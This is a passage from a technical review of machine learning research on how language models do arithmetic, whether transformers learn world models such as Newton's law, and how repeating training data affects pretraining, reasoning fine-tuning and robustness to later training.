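where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion. Some of these vectors directly raise the scores of certain answers. Only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were needed for correct sums, and the important neurons were partly different for each operation.

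Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. Neurons that depended on only one of the two numbers often passed information to later layers instead of raising the score of an answer.

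None of these rules can subtract by itself, but together they can single out one number. The table shows this with three made-up rules, each of which adds one point to every answer it fits.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

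The real model combines many more rules, with unequal weights. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It differs from a memorised table of sums because each rule covers many sums, and from an algorithm because the rules don't form a sequence of steps. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule the team had defined.

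#### Removing the rules

To test whether the rules caused the answers, the team switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other prompts. The model still got some answers right because each answer depends on several types of rule, and because some neurons were inactive on prompts their rule should have covered.

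In a second test, the team chose neurons separately for each prompt, using only the rules that the prompt's numbers and answer satisfied. Switching those neurons off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public copies from many stages of training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the team examined.

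Across the public copies, the rules accumulated gradually, starting from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. The team found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules applied to the sum, on average. The researchers had expected that errors might occur when too few rules covered a sum. For the wrong answers, however, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's score was slightly smaller. Rules that are each nearly right can therefore miss the answer, because nothing in the mechanism checks the result.

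#### How far the finding reaches

The team acknowledges that the types of rule are ones people could recognise in a plot. Other categories might describe the same neurons differently. The models also had to give the answer as the next token, so the results don't describe a model that works through a sum in writing.

Later work on a commercial model supports part of the account. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) summarises the finding by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the result's size. It does not carry from column to column either. But a lookup and an estimate that complement each other would be a more organised mechanism than an unordered bag of rules.

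### An exact algorithm in a smaller model

Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 much smaller transformers only on addition, subtraction or both. The models had two or three layers and about 10 million weights, and 29 of them made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions. The models represent each digit as a separate token and write the answer from left to right, so they have to account for every carry before they write the first digit.

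An earlier single-layer model had reached 99% accuracy using a simpler rule. It added the digits in each column and included a carry only if the digits in the column to the right added up to 10 or more by themselves. This works for 45 + 46, but the model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. It missed the carry from the middle column, whose digits add up to 9 and reach 10 only with the carry from the last column.

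The accurate models handle these cascades by giving each column one of three values. Let $D_n$ and $D'_n$ be the two digits in column $n$, counting from the right and starting at zero. Then

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \\ 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9, \end{cases}$$

where 1 means that the column certainly produces a carry, 0 that it certainly does not, and $U$ that this depends on the columns to its right. The rightmost column receives no carry, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. To resolve a $U$, the model looks to the right until it finds a 0 or a 1. The result, $SV_n$, is the true carry out of column $n$, and each digit of the answer is

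$$A_n = (D_n + D'_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10.$$

For 555 + 448, the columns from left to right have the values $U$, $U$ and 1. The carry from the last column changes both uncertain values to 1, so the answer begins with a 1. The two columns that add up to 9 each receive a carry and become 0, and the last column gives 3, so the answer is 1003.

Quirke and colleagues derived this algorithm from the trained models, then tested whether the models used it. An automatic search found every required step, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate models that could add. In one five-digit model, the team kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when the team kept 48 random components instead. In a harsher test, the team replaced the activations with ones from other questions, and the model retained 62%.

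In more detailed tests on four models, switching a single carry changed exactly the digit it should affect. The evidence for subtraction is weaker. Most models trained on subtraction alone missed the accuracy target. In a six-digit model trained on both operations, the components the search found at first preserved only about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer.

### Why the narrower model learned the more general rule

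The small models were trained on a far narrower range of subjects and formats than Llama 3, but their rule for addition covers more cases. Their training examples were still very varied, with new additions at every step. There are 10 billion different five-digit additions, too many for a model with 10 million weights to store.

Quirke and colleagues also chose training data to prevent the model from learning the simpler rule. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a given run of four such columns appears in only one random problem in 10,000. A model that ignores long cascades therefore makes very few errors on random data. The team found that their early models failed on these cascades and added many more of them to the training data. In the terms of the earlier two-feature example, this raised the share of training examples that contradict the heuristic.

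The two kinds of model also receive numbers in different forms. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so it receives 226 as one unit rather than three digits. Carrying from column to column requires separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process one digit at a time might give different results. General text also contains so much besides arithmetic that an occasional wrong sum hardly affects the average loss. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the two studies cannot show which matters most. The small models' rule is also general only in a limited sense, since each model was trained for numbers of a fixed length.

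Wide coverage of a narrow subject has also worked for a harder task. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to run programs in MicroPy, a very small programming language. Each step of a MicroPy program either looks something up or rewrites one expression, and there are only a few kinds of each. The training programs were random and meaningless, but the team generated them to cover every kind of step, including combinations that rarely come up by chance.

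The trained model then ran programs that people had written for purposes such as binary multiplication, and predicted every token correctly. Some of these took 7,552 lines to run, although no training program took more than 128. A separate procedure helped by deleting the intermediate steps after each finished sub-computation and keeping only the result, so the model never had to search through thousands of old lines. A long program therefore resembled a series of short steps like those in its training.

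### Testing a model by how it extrapolates

Circuits are very difficult to trace in large models, and a description of a model's parts may not predict what it will do with new data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a test called an inductive bias probe, which gives a model a few examples. Many rules could fit those examples, so the way the model extrapolates from them shows which rules it favours.

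The probe begins with a proposed state, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. In the board game Othello, this is the position of the pieces. Two games can reach the same position by playing the same moves in a different order, and a model that has learned to represent positions should treat both games alike.

For Othello, the procedure has four steps:

1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each position, and make a small data set of 100 games labelled in this way. Repeat this to get 100 data sets.
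2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained model on each data set.
3. Have every copy predict labels for the same set of other games.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of games, across all the copies.

No single prediction is right or wrong, because a position missing from a data set could have either label. What matters is whether games with the same position consistently get the same prediction. If $\phi(x)$ is the position reached in game $x$ and $m_D(x)$ is the prediction after fine-tuning on data set $D$, the two measures are

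$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big].$$

The first measure is high if the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and the second is high if it tells different states apart. A model that always predicts 1 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. The team rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

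A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on small data sets, however, it scored only 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both models to predict which colour had more pieces, the trained model was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained model 75.4%.

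The trained model was more likely to mistakenly give two different positions the same label if they allowed the same next moves. In a related experiment, another model often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but its version had the same legal moves as the real board. Training had only required predicting the next move, which can be done without distinguishing between positions that have the same legal moves.

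### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. The team asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law.

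They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of this state and fine-tuned the model on each. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

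They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions, with these results:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $\dfrac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$ |
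| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas leave out distance. A simple comparison method, which was given the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar known cases, produced Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the data provided.

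Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence that it did not use Newton's law is strong, but the formulas are weaker evidence that it contains several laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. If that model applies a single rule too complicated for a short formula, the search may still return a different poor fit for each sample.

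The team also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in case the large difference in mass between a sun and its planets had hidden the law, but the result was about as bad. They ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving each model 10 force values from an orbit of 450 points. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the test shows little about whether these models know Newton's law.

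### Changing the input and the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came largely from how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which intervals are close together, and it cannot compute a force without knowing distances.

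Liu and colleagues found that the published model had learned this only roughly. In its internal representation of the tokens, the direction that best matched the true coordinate had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds.

In small experiments on simple waves, they measured how the quality of this internal map depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of intervals $V$:

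$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, an equally good map with twice as many intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer intervals improves the map but makes the positions less precise.

The alternative is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the model predicted each position from its own earlier predictions, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of training data they tested.

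Even so, the model did not learn Newton's law. It appeared to have found Kepler's solution, which is to fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. When the model was given 100 past positions, its activations contained almost exact values for the size and shape of the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but less accurate values for the forces, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

The result changed when the team let the model see only the last two positions. The $R^2$ for the forces rose to about 0.999, and the values for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Newton's laws show why two positions are enough. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

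$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the sun's pull, where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. A model given only two positions has to compute something like this pull to predict the curve, while a model given 100 positions can extrapolate the curve from the path.

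This experiment was easier than the original. Each system had one planet and the same $GM$, so the force per unit mass depended only on the planet's position. The original experiment used suns and planets of different masses.

The two teams also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be read from the model's activations, but they did not test whether the model uses it when fine-tuned on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues designed their probe to test for such use, because several different states may be readable from the same activations. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

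### How much lies in the data and how much in the architecture

In the orbit experiments, both teams left out the pull of planets on one another, so every path was an ellipse and Kepler's geometry predicted it as well as Newton's law did. The form of the input and the length of the context determined which one the network learned. Simplicity bias fits this result only if we recognise that which rule is simpler depends on the input available to the network.

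Architecture also mattered when the data stayed the same. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a simple game in which a marker moves along a line of five squares. All five always predicted a legal move. On the measure of whether a network treats equal states alike, an LSTM, which reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78, and a transformer scored 0.48.

The addition models show that transformers can still learn an exact rule when given separate digits and enough examples of the difficult cases. The architecture therefore doesn't make Llama 3's bag of heuristics unavoidable. In Bhatia's puzzle, the most obvious gap is that the data contain almost no examples that start from an easy board.

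None of these experiments varies the data and the architecture independently on the same task, so they can't show exactly how much each contributes. They do show that the form of the input also influences which rule a model learns when several fit the data.

Changing the architecture can make a model's predictions less accurate. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, models with longer contexts predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who judged the models only by their predictions would have chosen Kepler's solution. Limiting the context to two positions also required knowing what kind of law to look for. Quirke and colleagues needed less advance knowledge to improve their data. They found the kinds of sums their models got wrong and trained on more of those, which is possible wherever someone can recognise a wrong answer.

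## What repeating the same examples changes

The small addition models were trained on new sums at every step. Human-written text is limited, so developers often train models on the same examples several times. This reduces the number of distinct texts used in training, even if those texts cover many subjects.

Experiments on repetition often change more than one thing. If a developer replaces 5,000 worked solutions with 500 and shows each one ten times, the model trains on repeated texts but also on fewer problems. Separating these effects requires a second model trained on the same 500 problems ten times each, with a different solution each time, but few experiments include this comparison.

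### A small part of the data repeated many times

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues pre-trained language models on data in which 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. When that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as a model half its size. Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repeats.

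Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same number of training tokens, which was too few for the large models and far more than the small ones needed. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, redid the experiment with an amount of data suited to each model's size. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights and again drew 10% of the tokens from repeated documents. Within each set of runs, they varied only how often those documents appeared, using fewer distinct documents when they repeated each one more, so the amount of computation stayed the same.

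Loss on new text again peaked in the middle. The smallest model did worst when about 50,000 tokens of text appeared 1,400 times, and the largest when about 4.5 million tokens appeared 155 times. At the peaks, loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. But loss falls so slowly as computation increases that even a small rise is expensive. From runs without repetition, the team estimated the relation

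$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times 10^5\, C^{-0.317},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With the largest model's budget, using a third less computation raises the loss by only about 2.6% according to this formula. The worst repetition setting had roughly that effect. The model did as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation, although 90% of its tokens were new. The formula rests on six runs, so the team treats the exact percentage as an estimate and the peak itself as the firmer result.

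Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the peak occurs where a model can just about memorise the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression given only some of the inputs that determine the answer, so the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to transformers. The missing inputs act like noise, and repeating an example gives its noise more weight. A small pool of repeated examples can distort only a small part of the fitted rule, and in a large pool the noise averages out, so pools of intermediate size do the most harm.

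The most damaging number of repeats fell as models grew, by a factor of about nine for every tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model with 8 billion weights would be damaged most by about seven repeats. That model would be more than 20 times the size of the largest one tested, and the team warns against using the formula to make exact predictions for very large models.

### A whole corpus repeated a few times

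Developers who run short of text usually repeat all of it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of this repetition. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion weights, had only 0.5% higher loss on held-out text after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

They summarised the results with a formula for effective data, the number of new tokens that would have been as useful as the repeated ones:

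$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant $R^*$, which the team estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Epochs | Tokens processed, as a multiple of $U$ | Equivalent new tokens, as a multiple of $U$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
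| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 44 | 44 | 15.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 16 |

Training for four epochs on the same data is nearly as good as training once on four times as much data, but no amount of repetition is worth more than having 16 times the data. This is consistent with the damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured, because their models were trained on the repeated documents far more often, and those documents made up a much larger share of the training than their number would suggest.

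The formula allows extra epochs to become useless but never harmful, yet some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares effective-data formulas like this one with formulas that add a separate penalty for overfitting. On runs with several epochs, the effective-data formulas reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.63, while those with a penalty reached 0.95 to 0.99.

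### Raising the limit

The number of useful epochs also depends on how developers train the model. They often limit overfitting with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, when data are fixed and computation is plentiful, the best weight decay is 30 times stronger than usual. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, strong weight decay reduces the overfitting penalty for repeated data by about 70%. It also makes models slightly worse when they see all their data only once, so the usual setting makes sense for the single-pass training it was chosen for.

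Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that several other habits from single-pass training, including the use of large batches, no longer suit training on repeated data. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on a billion tokens, did best after 8 epochs when each batch held 512 text sequences. With batches of 64, it did best after 20 epochs and reached a lower loss. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of how to change the weights, and Min suggests that this noise makes overfitting less likely. Training with small batches is slow, however, because the steps have to run one after another. Min extrapolates that training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens this way could take over 20 years.

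Another of Min's experiments changed how the same documents appeared in each epoch. In pre-training, developers usually join documents and cut them into sequences of equal length, here 4,096 tokens. Min compared three procedures with the large batch size:

| What changes between epochs | Lowest loss | Best number of epochs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 3.205 | 8 |
| Which sequences share a batch | 3.124 | 8 |
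| Which documents share a sequence, and which sequences share a batch | 3.064 | 24 |

The documents were identical in all three cases, so some of the harm from repetition came from showing them in the same arrangement each time. Rearranging documents within sequences helped much less with small batches, where the loss fell only from 2.977 to 2.971. Adding weight decay to the model's token representations, and using the same representations for input and output, lowered the loss to 2.946 and moved the best stopping point to 32 epochs.

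All these results concern a model's loss on more text of the same kind. They are useful for deciding how long to pre-train on a fixed collection, but loss on similar text can be a poor guide to the effects of repetition in fine-tuning.

### The repetition advantage in fine-tuning

Some well-known methods for teaching models to reason train repeatedly on very little data. Two of them, s1 and LIMO, each use no more than about a thousand worked solutions. s1 makes 5 passes over its set, and LIMO makes 15. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether this repetition is an advantage or only a drawback that has to be accepted when data is limited.

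The researchers fine-tuned base models on long chains of thought covering mathematics, coding, following instructions and general conversation. They drew nine training sets from the same collection, ranging from 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained the models for 1 to 256 epochs.

The comparison holds the number of weight updates fixed. The team used a batch size of one, so the number of updates equals the number of examples multiplied by the number of passes over them. For example, 51,200 updates can be one pass over 51,200 examples, 32 passes over 1,600, or 128 passes over 400. The team trained every combination from the beginning with its own learning-rate schedule. They chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, that gave the best result for a single pass over the largest set. This should have favoured the single pass.

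The tests were two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On average, the model Olmo3-7B answered 17% correctly after one pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. The next table gives the results for the full budget. "Tokens matched" is the share of tokens in a sample of the training answers that matched the model's most likely prediction. A value of 100% means the model had memorised those answers.

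| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B: accuracy (%) | Olmo3-7B: tokens matched (%) | Qwen3-8B: accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: tokens matched (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 78.8 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
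| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B's accuracy rose until the model had nearly memorised its training answers, then stayed level. Qwen3-4B memorised its data sooner. Its accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128, which was still higher than after one epoch. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also declined, but more slowly. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore propose memorisation as a signal to stop adding epochs.

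As the number of epochs rose, the models solved more problems even though their loss on held-out examples from the same collection increased. The loss increased because the models became very confident in predictions that differed from those examples. Stopping when held-out loss began to rise, as is usual, would have ended training much too early. A rising loss doesn't have to mean worse reasoning, because the SFT loss measures only how well the model predicts the supplied answer.

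The team also checked for forgetting with MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. They compared many passes over 200 examples with single passes over larger sets, keeping the number of adjustments the same. Both kinds of training lowered the score somewhat, but repetition lowered it less. The test compares the probabilities a model gives each answer option, so it shows that the models still favoured the correct answers. It doesn't show whether they kept other abilities, such as writing in many styles.

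Repeating examples worked better than training on new ones for the same number of steps, but more data still helped when its quality was good. In another experiment, the team trained Olmo3-7B on solutions written by a model with 8 billion weights. When they allowed four times as many updates, the best average share of problems solved in at least one attempt rose from 55.0% to 66.6%. With solutions from a much weaker model, it fell from 54.0% to 49.5%.

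### Much of the gain came from finishing

Part of the improvement came from the models finishing more of their responses, rather than from better reasoning. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses, and the rest ran to the 30,000-token limit. After 32 epochs, it finished about 89%. An unfinished response has no final answer, so it gets no credit even if its reasoning was sound.

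Kopiczko and colleagues give a detailed breakdown for GPQA:

| Epochs | Answers finished (%) | All answers correct (%) | Finished answers correct (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 16 | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so on this test repetition mainly taught the model to finish its reasoning.

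This doesn't prove that the reasoning stayed the same. The single-epoch model finished only a third of its answers, and those may have been to the easier questions. The model trained for 16 epochs was about as accurate while finishing nearly all of its answers, so it may have become better at difficult questions. Testing this would require comparing the models on the same questions or helping the single-epoch model stop. The breakdown also covers only GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, and not the mathematics problems.

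Another experiment provides evidence that the models were learning how to conduct a long chain of thought more than how to solve particular problems. Kopiczko and colleagues trained some models only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. After 16 epochs, these models scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems and 29.3% on GPQA, while models trained only on correct solutions scored 37.3% and 23.4%. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have made them more instructive. They also suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may bring out abilities a base model already has. They do not explain why complete memorisation coincided with the best results.

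### What happens when training continues

All these tests took place right after fine-tuning. But developers often train a reasoning model again, for example to make it follow everyday instructions, and companies adapt released models to their own tasks. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning survives this further training.

The main experiment used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other mathematics problems. These solutions taught it almost nothing new, so later differences between the models had to come from how Sheikh presented the solutions. Three copies of the model each received 140 updates of 32 examples:

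- The **drilled** model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The **once-trained** model saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each.
- The **fresh-solution** model visited the drilled model's 579 problems in the same order and equally often, but saw a different correct solution at each visit.

The comparison by Kopiczko and colleagues lacks a control like the fresh-solution model, which is trained on as few problems as the drilled model but hardly ever on the same text twice. If training on few problems caused the damage, this model would be damaged too.

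Sheikh then trained all three on material unrelated to mathematics. The mildest stage was a single pass over 8,544 everyday instructions with answers written by people, at the same learning rate as before. Two harsher stages lasted 20 updates but used three times that learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used short puzzles whose training answers contained no reasoning.

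The tests used 221 mathematics problems with four attempts at each. Sheikh supplied the marker that opens a model's reasoning section, so that every model reasoned before it answered. Without it, none of the models Sheikh checked did so after the harsher instruction stage. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | After reasoning training | After one epoch of instructions | After harsher instruction stage | After harsher answer-only stage |
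|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Before the later training, the drilled model performed as well as the others. One pass over ordinary instructions lowered its score by 9.4 percentage points, while the once-trained and fresh-solution models held steady. The gap grew in the harsher stages. The fresh-solution model stayed within a point of the once-trained one, so the damage in this experiment came from repeating the same texts, and having only 579 problems did no measurable harm.

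The number of passes mattered. Copies of the drilled 9-billion-weight model saved after about one and three passes lost at most about three points in the harsher stages. Two other models lost a lot in one of those stages after only three passes, so no one number of passes is safe for all models.

#### With a stronger model's solutions

Recipes such as s1 and LIMO use solutions from a stronger model, so Sheikh repeated the comparison with solutions by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The drilled model fell from 95.0% to 33.7% after the harsher instruction stage and to 1.1% after the answer-only stage. The once-trained and fresh-solution versions stayed around 95%.

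At the lower learning rate, the difference was much smaller. After 60 updates on instructions, the drilled model had lost 6.9 points more than the once-trained one, whereas Sheikh had predicted a difference of at least 10 points.

### The reasoning was hidden and easy to restore

Retraining showed that the later stage had not erased the model's ability to do mathematics, even though its score had fallen from 95% to 22.5%. Sheikh trained the damaged models on the base model's solutions to new problems. After the harsher instruction stage, a single update raised the drilled model's score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in all, brought it to 93.9%. The model damaged by the answer-only stage rose from 22.5% to 92.8% in five updates.

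Those examples contained mathematics, so they might have retaught some of it. Sheikh therefore tried 20 updates on reasoned answers to ordinary chat prompts, which showed how to lay out a chain of thought but contained almost no mathematics. Accuracy returned to 94.0% and 92.3%. The later training had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it, much as models in Zheng and colleagues' experiments stopped using facts they had retained.

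Supplying the opening marker wasn't enough, because the drilled model often stopped generating soon afterwards. After the answer-only stage, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped too early recovered 41% of the additional loss after the harsher instruction stage but only 6.5% after the answer-only stage.

A company that fine-tunes a drilled model on its own documents and then stops will have a model that reasons badly, and easy recovery is of little use if the company doesn't know the model needs it. The training method may also partly explain why recovery was easy. Sheikh used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the base model's abilities were still present. It is unknown whether models recover as easily when training changes all the weights.

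#### Replaying a few of the original solutions

Mixing in earlier training data prevented the drilled model's extra loss in a milder stage of training. Sheikh ran 60 updates on instructions at the lower learning rate and replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch with solutions from the model's own reasoning training. The drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained one without this replay but 1.1 points more with it, a gap small enough to be chance.

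The texts that helped when replayed were the same ones that had harmed the drilled model in the previous stage, when it saw them about eight times. Sheikh didn't test replay in the harsher stages. Replay also requires access to the original data, which someone adapting a released model often lacks.

### Confidence alone did not explain the damage

Sheikh looked for a way to detect a drilled model before it fails. One measure compares how likely the base model's own solutions are under the base model and under the trained one:

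$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens counted in those solutions, $q_i$ is the base model's probability for token $i$ given the preceding text, and $r_i$ is the trained model's probability for the same token. A value of zero means that, on average, the tokens are as likely under the trained model as under the base model. For the drilled model, $B$ was 0.111, which means that each token was about 10% less likely on average than under the base model. For the other two models, $B$ was close to zero.

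About 63% of the change came from sharpening, at positions where the drilled model's most likely token was the same as the base model's but had become more probable. For example, a base model might choose "so" 70% of the time and "therefore" 30%, whereas a drilled one might choose "so" 95% of the time. Repetition might harm the model by leaving it with too few alternative ways to continue.

To test this, Sheikh made a model sharper without repeating any texts. Sheikh trained it on one solution to each of nearly 4,480 problems. The base model had generated these solutions at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The sharpened model's $B$ was 0.082, about three-quarters of the drilled model's value. Yet it scored 95.0% after the harsher instruction stage and 92.4% after the answer-only stage, almost as well as the once-trained model.

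Sharpening alone therefore doesn't seem to make reasoning fragile, unless the fragility begins somewhere between 0.082 and 0.111. The test also doesn't show that the two models were sharper in the same places. On an arithmetic task, one model had a very low $B$ and still lost 27.1 points, which is further evidence against a simple link. A high $B$ distinguished the drilled models in the main comparisons, but developers can't use it to predict how much a model will lose.

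The model is left closely fitted to a few hundred particular texts. Sheikh suggests that this may make it unusually sensitive to any later change in its weights, but hasn't tested the idea. A small change could move the model away from such a narrow solution and another could return it, which would be consistent with both the large losses and the quick recovery.

### When the skill is new

The main experiment only reshaped a skill that the base model already had. To study a new skill, Sheikh chose the multiplication of two five-digit numbers in base 7, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The base model could often solve these problems with a much higher limit, but it solved only 0.2% of them within 2,048 tokens, so training had to teach it a shorter method.

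| Model | After training on the skill (%) | After 60 mild updates on instructions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drilled: 579 problems, one solution each | 37.9 | 26.6 |
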